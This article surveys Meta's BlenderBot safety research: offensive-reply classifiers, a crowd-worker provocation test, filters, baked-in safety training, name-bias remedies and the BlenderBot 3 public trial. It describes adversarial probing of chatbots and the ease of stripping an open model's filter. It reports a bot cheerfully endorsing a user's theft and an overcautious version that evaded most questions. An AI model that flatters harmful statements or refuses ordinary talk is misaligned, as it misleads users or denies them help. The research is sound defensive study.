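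These figures depend on the classifier, which Dinan, Humeau and colleagues had developed at the same laboratory and described in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019). They counted a message as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly online chat between strangers. They first trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowd workers then wrote offensive messages that it wrongly marked as safe, and the researchers retrained it on those messages. Over three rounds of this, the workers found it increasingly hard to write offensive messages that the classifier missed.

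The classifier still made many mistakes. After the third round, it caught 86% of the offensive comments in a test set from Wikipedia, but 29% of the comments it flagged were not offensive. On the workers' deliberately tricky messages, it scored 67.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flags that are correct. Context made the task harder. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself, but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" A version that Dinan and colleagues trained to read the preceding conversation scored an F1 of 66.4 on tricky messages of this kind.

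The classifier may also have been biased towards the fine-tuned model, because many of the safe examples in its training data came from ConvAI2, one of BlenderBot's fine-tuning datasets. It could have learned to treat ConvAI2's style as a sign of safety, in which case part of the improvement in the table reflects style. The word list doesn't have this problem and also shows a decline, but it misses most of what the classifier flags.

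The paper gave no such measurements for the two larger models, including the 2.7-billion-parameter version that did best in the human ratings. Six months later, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) reported similar results for that version. The classifier flagged 10.0% of its replies on Reddit contexts and 1.8% on ConvAI2 contexts. In both studies the contexts came from existing conversations, so nobody was trying to provoke the chatbot. Later tests found it far less safe when someone was.

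Roller and colleagues said that removing offensive text from the training data would not have been enough, because generative models tend to copy their context, so a user could still supply offensive language and have the model repeat it. The same tendency made BlenderBot claim to own a dog when the user had one. Xu and colleagues added that a model trained without hostile messages would not learn how to answer them, though people often send them to chatbots. They tested filtering on a model with 400 million parameters by removing about 30% of its pre-training data. The share of flagged replies on Reddit contexts fell from 15.9% to 5.8%.

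### The decision to release

Facebook released the code anyway, along with both the pre-trained and fine-tuned parameters of all three versions. ParlAI, Facebook's open-source software for dialogue research, included a program for chatting with the models that had a built-in safety filter. According to ParlAI's *Safe Local Human* documentation page, the filter checks messages with both a word list and a classifier by default, but users can choose just one or turn the filter off.

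The release included no measures against gender bias. Some of the researchers had previously reduced such bias by training a model to control how many gendered words it used. Roller and colleagues called the results a preliminary success and recommended the method for future updates.

The 2020 paper warned that the researchers had "not mitigated all safety issues" and that good behaviour remained a major challenge for any chatbot offered to the public. It added that people expect a chatbot to behave better than the average person, though it understands much less of what it is saying. The 2021 version keeps the general warning but drops the sentence about unmitigated issues. That sentence remains on the project page, and ParlAI's page for the chatbot's successor, *BlenderBot 2.0*, repeats it. VentureBeat listed six of the chatbot's limitations in its report on the release.

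The researchers argued for openness on the grounds that outsiders can fully assess a model only if they can use it. Facebook AI said that progress depends on researchers being able to reproduce and build on the best existing systems. The researchers applied this to safety too. They said access would help others understand and fix the remaining problems, and they recommended the models for that purpose. Withholding Meena, by contrast, protected the public from its faults but prevented outsiders from testing it.

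This arrangement was weak because the filter was separate from the model. Xu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on BlenderBot, pointed out that users of an open-source model can ignore or remove such a filter. It also takes extra computing power and makes the system harder to share, which gives even well-meaning developers a reason to leave it out. One advantage of a separate filter is that developers can replace it with a better one without retraining the chatbot. But anyone who downloaded BlenderBot's parameters could run the model without a filter, and no technical measure enforced the recommendation to use the model for safety research.

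## How later work at Meta tested and acted on the warnings

In October 2020, Xu and colleagues also reported what happened when people tried to provoke BlenderBot. Smith was not an author of their paper, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*.

### The provocation test

The researchers asked crowd workers to hold 14-turn conversations with several chatbots, including the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. The workers had to talk naturally while trying to draw out an offensive reply, and they marked each reply as acceptable or not. Many started with swearing, which existing safety classifiers easily detect, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions on sensitive subjects. After that, workers sent fewer offensive messages but got more offensive replies. They also succeeded more often later in a conversation, probably because they had found that chatbot's weak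 points.

The researchers used these conversations to build a fixed test of 180 unfinished dialogues. Each chatbot wrote the next reply in each dialogue, and three people judged each reply. In the table, engagingness is the share of ACUTE-Eval judgments that favoured each chatbot over the unmodified BlenderBot.

| Chatbot | Acceptable replies | Engagingness against BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | 55.0% | – |
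| Reddit pre-training only | 57.2% | 39% |
| BlenderBot with Dinan and colleagues' classifier | 78.2% | 55% |
| BlenderBot with a newer classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| BlenderBot with a classifier trained on provocation | 94.4% | 47% |
| The same, plus a classifier for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% |
| BlenderBot with "baked-in" safety | 75.6% | 46% |

Fine-tuning had roughly halved the share of flagged replies on ordinary Reddit contexts, but it gave no protection here. The first two rows differ by only four replies out of 180, which is well within chance.

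One likely reason is that BlenderBot tends to agree with the user. When a user said they go to the park to take people's belongings, it replied that this sounded like a lot of fun, asked about pets and mentioned having a dog. Roller and colleagues had complained about these stock phrases, which are harmless in most conversations.

The raters also estimated how many people would object to each unacceptable reply. They thought that 12.2% of BlenderBot's replies would offend most people, and that another 18.3% would offend fewer than one person in ten.

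### Filtering the replies

In the filtered versions, a classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it flags either, the chatbot suggests a new topic, picked at random from 1,087 topics the researchers considered safe. In the park example, the filtered chatbot suggested talking about Cheetos.

Training the classifier on the provocation conversations raised the share of acceptable replies to 94.4%, with no significant loss of engagingness. The retrained classifier also interrupted ordinary conversations less often, changing the subject in 0.3% of replies, compared with 4.9% for Dinan and colleagues' classifier. Adding the topic classifier, which steers away from subjects such as politics, religion and medical advice, raised that figure to 4.8%.

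The 94.4% figure probably overstates the protection against a determined user. The test dialogues came from attacks on six other versions of BlenderBot, none of which had this classifier. Someone talking to the filtered chatbot could search for its weak points, as the crowd workers had learned to do with the others. Even the fixed test revealed some. When asked about its least favourite country, the filtered chatbot said that it lived in the United States and hated it there. Xu and colleagues also pointed out that all their annotators were English speakers in the United States, and that relying on agreement among several raters can miss what offends a minority.

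### Baking safety into the model

A filter is easy to remove from an open-source chatbot, so Xu and colleagues tried to train the same behaviour into the model itself. For each training example with context $x$ and human reply $y$, they replaced the reply that the model should learn with

$$\tilde{y} = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the classifier flags } y \text{ or the last message in } x, \\ y & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

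where $s$ is a suggestion to change the subject. Training then proceeds as usual, and the finished model needs no classifier.

Using this method during fine-tuning cut the share of flagged replies on Reddit contexts from 10.0% to 0.9%. The model scored 75.6% in the provocation test, compared with 87.2% when the same classifier was used as a filter. It also became evasive, changing the subject in 66.1% of its replies on Reddit contexts. Giving the altered examples a third of the weight reduced this to 29.3% but raised the share of flagged replies to 3.3%. In ordinary conversations with people, the model almost never changed the subject, which explains why its engagingness did not fall significantly.

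Two other methods made replies less offensive in ordinary contexts but did not help against provocation. One, from earlier work by Smith and others, trains a chatbot to write in a requested style. On a 400-million-parameter model, asking for a "calm" style cut the flagged share on Reddit contexts from 16.1% to 3.8%. In the provocation test, the calm version scored 60.0%, compared with 62.2% for the version without a requested style.

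The other was the gender-bias method that Roller and colleagues had recommended for future updates. With it, BlenderBot used about half as many gendered words and was no less engaging, but its provocation score stayed at 55.6%. Xu and colleagues still recommended the method because the provocation test did not measure gender bias. The method relies on a fixed list of gendered words, and a chatbot can treat men and women differently without using any of them.

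### Smith's study of names

In *Hi, my name is Martha* (2021), Smith and Adina Williams, also of Facebook AI Research, looked for these less obvious differences. They had two copies of BlenderBot talk to each other for 12 turns, with personas from BlendedSkillTalk. The first speaker always opened with "Hi! My name is" followed by one of 383 names associated mainly with women or mainly with men in the United States.

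A classifier from earlier research then guessed the first speaker's gender from each later message. If the messages carried no information about gender, it would be right half the time. Smith and Williams therefore defined bias as

$$\text{bias} = 100 \times (\text{share of correct guesses} - 0.5).$$

A bias of 1.40 points means the classifier was right 51.40% of the time. It is not the share of messages that were biased, because the classifier may miss some differences. The second column shows how closely the occupations mentioned after women's and men's names matched the gender balance of those occupations in the US workforce.

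| Chatbot | Bias (points) | Correlation with US occupations |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | 1.40 | 0.58 |
| BlenderBot, 400 million | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| BlenderBot, 90 million | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| DialoGPT, 345 million | 0.57 | 0.23 |

These gaps are small but unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers generated about 920,000 conversations per model. Even if each conversation counted as a single guess, the standard error would be about $50/\sqrt{920{,}000} \approx 0.05$ points.

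The largest model was the most biased, but bias did not rise steadily with size. The comparison can't isolate the effect of size because the models' training also differed. Smith and Williams trained the 400-million-parameter version to imitate the largest one, while the 90-million-parameter version was trained on less filtered Reddit comments.

The bias also affected what the chatbots discussed. They used words such as "mom", "mall" and "fashion" more often after a woman's name, and words such as "finance", "poker" and "engineering" more often after a man's. The effect was strongest early in the conversation, and it was stronger for names that belong almost exclusively to one gender (1.53 points) than for the most ambiguous names (0.15).

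With a longer list of 732 names, Smith and Williams also found differences by race and ethnicity. Of all the replies containing "interesting name", 64% followed names associated with Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. Other differences came from a single name. Over 90% of the replies containing "real name" followed "Prince", because the chatbot asked whether Prince Rogers Nelson was a real name or a nickname. The chatbot also responded oddly to Martha, the name in the paper's title. When the first speaker gave that name, the chatbot often asked in capital letters why she had said it.

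### Three remedies for name bias

All three remedies fine-tuned the 2.7-billion-parameter model on its own conversations.

**Name scrambling** replaces the first speaker's name with a random one. A conversation about shopping that began with "Danielle" might now begin with "Josh", so the name no longer predicts the topic.

**Controlled generation** adds a label to each training example to mark the reply as biased or neutral, then always requests a neutral reply when the chatbot is in use. In one version, the gender classifier supplied the labels. In the other, the researchers calculated how much more often each token appeared after names of the relevant gender than in all conversations, and labelled a message as biased if the average of these values across its tokens was high.

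**Unlikelihood training**, which Roller and colleagues had used against stock phrases, here penalised tokens that the model overused with names of one gender. The token-level version applied the penalty to the next token of an existing reply, and the sequence-level version applied it to whole replies that the model generated during training.

To see whether the remedies worked beyond names, Smith and Williams also tried openings in which the first speaker used an adjective and a gendered noun, such as "woman" or "man".

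| Model | Bias after names | Bias after gendered nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 1.40 | 2.92 |
| Fine-tuned on its own conversations, no remedy | 1.10 | 2.47 |
| Name scrambling | 0.15 | 2.32 |
| Controlled generation, gender classifier | 0.89 | 2.85 |
| Controlled generation, token frequencies | 0.12 | 1.75 |
| Unlikelihood, token-level | 1.10 | 1.99 |
| Unlikelihood, sequence-level | 0.34 | 1.26 |

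The second row is the fairest baseline because Smith and Williams generated the original model's conversations with beam search and a 20-token minimum, but used greedy search without that minimum for all the others. The drop from 1.40 to 1.10 therefore reflects extra training and different decoding. Token-level unlikelihood produced no further improvement on names.

Name scrambling worked well on names but barely reduced the bias after gendered nouns, from 2.47 to 2.32. This makes sense because it only breaks the link between a name and a topic. Sequence-level unlikelihood penalises the gendered content and halved the bias after nouns. Controlled generation with token frequencies has the lowest average on names, but only because the two speakers' biases, 0.50 and −0.20, partly cancel out, whereas name scrambling left both speakers close to zero.

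The researchers then asked crowd workers to compare the best version of each remedy with the original model. None was significantly less engaging than the original. Raters found controlled generation slightly more human and unlikelihood training slightly less so, though each difference was significant for only one of the two speakers. Smith and Williams recommended choosing a remedy to suit the model's purpose, such as name scrambling for a program that schedules meetings and must treat all names alike.

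Whether a chatbot should ignore names is debatable. Smith and Williams counted any measurable difference as bias, but acknowledged that some users may want a chatbot to respond to their identity and may feel erased if it doesn't. They chose neutrality as a starting point until users can control this. They also noted that their data covered only two genders and left out Indigenous and multiracial people, and that some of the name lists were not based on how people described their own race. The main measurements came from chatbots talking with each other, not with people.

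### Memory and web search

BlenderBot 2, released in 2021, addressed two other faults described in the original paper by adding a long-term memory and internet search. It also used baked-in safety training. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a third version, which kept the memory and search. Smith was one of the paper's 18 authors.

After a user's message, BlenderBot 3 writes a short note if there is something worth storing. A message about a black cat might produce the note "I have a black cat." Before later replies, the model determines whether a stored note is needed and, if so, adds it to the context. This keeps the fact available after the original message has dropped out of the context. To search, the model writes a query, copies a relevant passage from the results and bases its reply on that passage.

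Shuster and colleagues compared the versions in short conversations on a wide range of topics, with crowd workers marking each reply:

| Version | Knowledgeable | Factually incorrect | Engaging | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 14.7% | 5.1% | 93.9% | 4.32 |
| BlenderBot 2 | 22.9% | 3.1% | 92.5% | 4.11 |
| BlenderBot 3, 3 billion | 46.3% | 3.3% | 89.0% | 4.27 |
| BlenderBot 3, 175 billion | 46.4% | 2.1% | 88.1% | 4.45 |

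The newer versions used more knowledge and made fewer factual errors. The two BlenderBot 3 models of different sizes scored almost the same on knowledge, so the gain did not come from size. BlenderBot 1 still had the most engaging replies, and the largest BlenderBot 3's final rating was not significantly higher than BlenderBot 1's.

The gap was much wider in another test, in which workers asked a chatbot for help with one of about 1,000 tasks. They rated 24.8% of BlenderBot 1's replies as good, compared with 33.2% for BlenderBot 2 and 64.8% for the largest BlenderBot 3. This supports Roller and colleagues' suspicion that small talk had hidden their chatbot's lack of knowledge.

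BlenderBot 3 reused data from the earlier work, but not BlenderBot 1's parameters. The two larger versions started from OPT, a language model that Meta had released. Shuster and colleagues then fine-tuned on many datasets, including EmpatheticDialogues and BlendedSkillTalk, both from papers Smith co-wrote. BlendedSkillTalk also helped teach the model when to access its memory. The training data for the new safety classifier included the provocation conversations from 2020. Shuster and colleagues also cite the 2021 name study, but the safeguards they describe include none of its three remedies.

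They did use Smith's later work to measure bias. HolisticBias, which Smith and others published in 2022, inserts terms for different groups into template sentences. Its score is the percentage of term pairs, such as two nationalities, for which the model's perplexities differ significantly. The average was 77% for the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, 74% for the largest version and 73% for OPT before fine-tuning. The larger BlenderBot 3 was slightly less biased by this measure, unlike in the 2021 study, but the two studies used different measures and differently trained models.

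### BlenderBot 3 in public

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States through a public website in August 2022. The developers returned to a separate safety filter because the 2020 experiments had found it safer than training the model itself to avoid unsafe replies. The filter checked messages from both the user and the chatbot with a classifier and a keyword list, and the system gave prepared answers on subjects such as self-harm. Users could also report bad replies. Meta released the two smaller models openly but required researchers to apply for the largest, reasoning that larger models have more potential for misuse.

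Without the filter, the largest model was safer than BlenderBot 1 in ordinary conversation but not in adversarial conversation. When the context was both unsafe and adversarial, automatic tools flagged 27.8% of the largest model's replies, compared with 16.1% of BlenderBot 1's.

Smith also co-wrote *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up paper that analysed 227,637 conversations from about the first three months of the public trial. It classed about a quarter of them as adversarial because the safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. Crowd workers who reviewed a sample judged 0.59% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. They judged 10.3% of users' messages inappropriate.

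The overall rate for the chatbot was 1.1%, which would be about 30,000 of its 2.8 million messages, all of which had passed the filter. Users reported only 0.1% of messages as inappropriate, so user reports alone would have given a much lower estimate.

The public's behaviour also depended on publicity. In a small trial before the launch, with users recruited through advertisements, far fewer people tried to provoke the chatbot. After the launch drew media coverage, many conversations turned to divisive politics or to Meta and its chief executive.

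### Learning from the public conversations

The 2023 paper used these conversations to train BlenderBot 3x. The researchers trained a separate model on crowd workers' and users' ratings to distinguish good replies from bad ones, then trained the chatbot to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. In a test with crowd workers that used only safe contexts, the share of good replies rose from 85.3% to 94.4%. This improvement in ordinary conversation doesn't show whether the chatbot became better at resisting provocation.

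To improve safety, Xu and colleagues returned to the baked-in method with the 3-billion-parameter model. In the most adversarial contexts, 64.2% of the original model's replies were safe. Training it to give a single prepared reply to unsafe messages raised this to 99.4%, but the model then gave that reply in almost every context, and its estimated share of good replies fell to 39.7%. They fixed this by varying the prepared replies to mention the user's topic and by penalising the model for giving them in safe conversations. The improved version scored 99.6% on safety and 90.4% on quality.

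This largely removes the evasiveness found in 2020, at least by automatic measures. But the safety score may be too high, because the same classifier selected the unsafe training examples and evaluated the results.

The researchers also retrained the safety filter on the public conversations, which raised its F1 score on them from 51.4 to 98.4. The old filter was bound to score poorly on these conversations because it had been running during the trial, so any unsafe replies that reached users were ones it had missed. On the deliberately tricky messages that Dinan and colleagues had collected in 2019, the new filter scored 78.7, compared with 86.2 for the old one.

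Meta released about six million messages from the public trial for other researchers to use. The ParlAI projects page lists all four versions, from BlenderBot 1 to 3x. Development of the software behind them has stopped. According to a notice on ParlAI's *General Discussions* page, its owner archived the code on 3 November 2023. Outsiders can still copy the code but can't contribute fixes to the original project.
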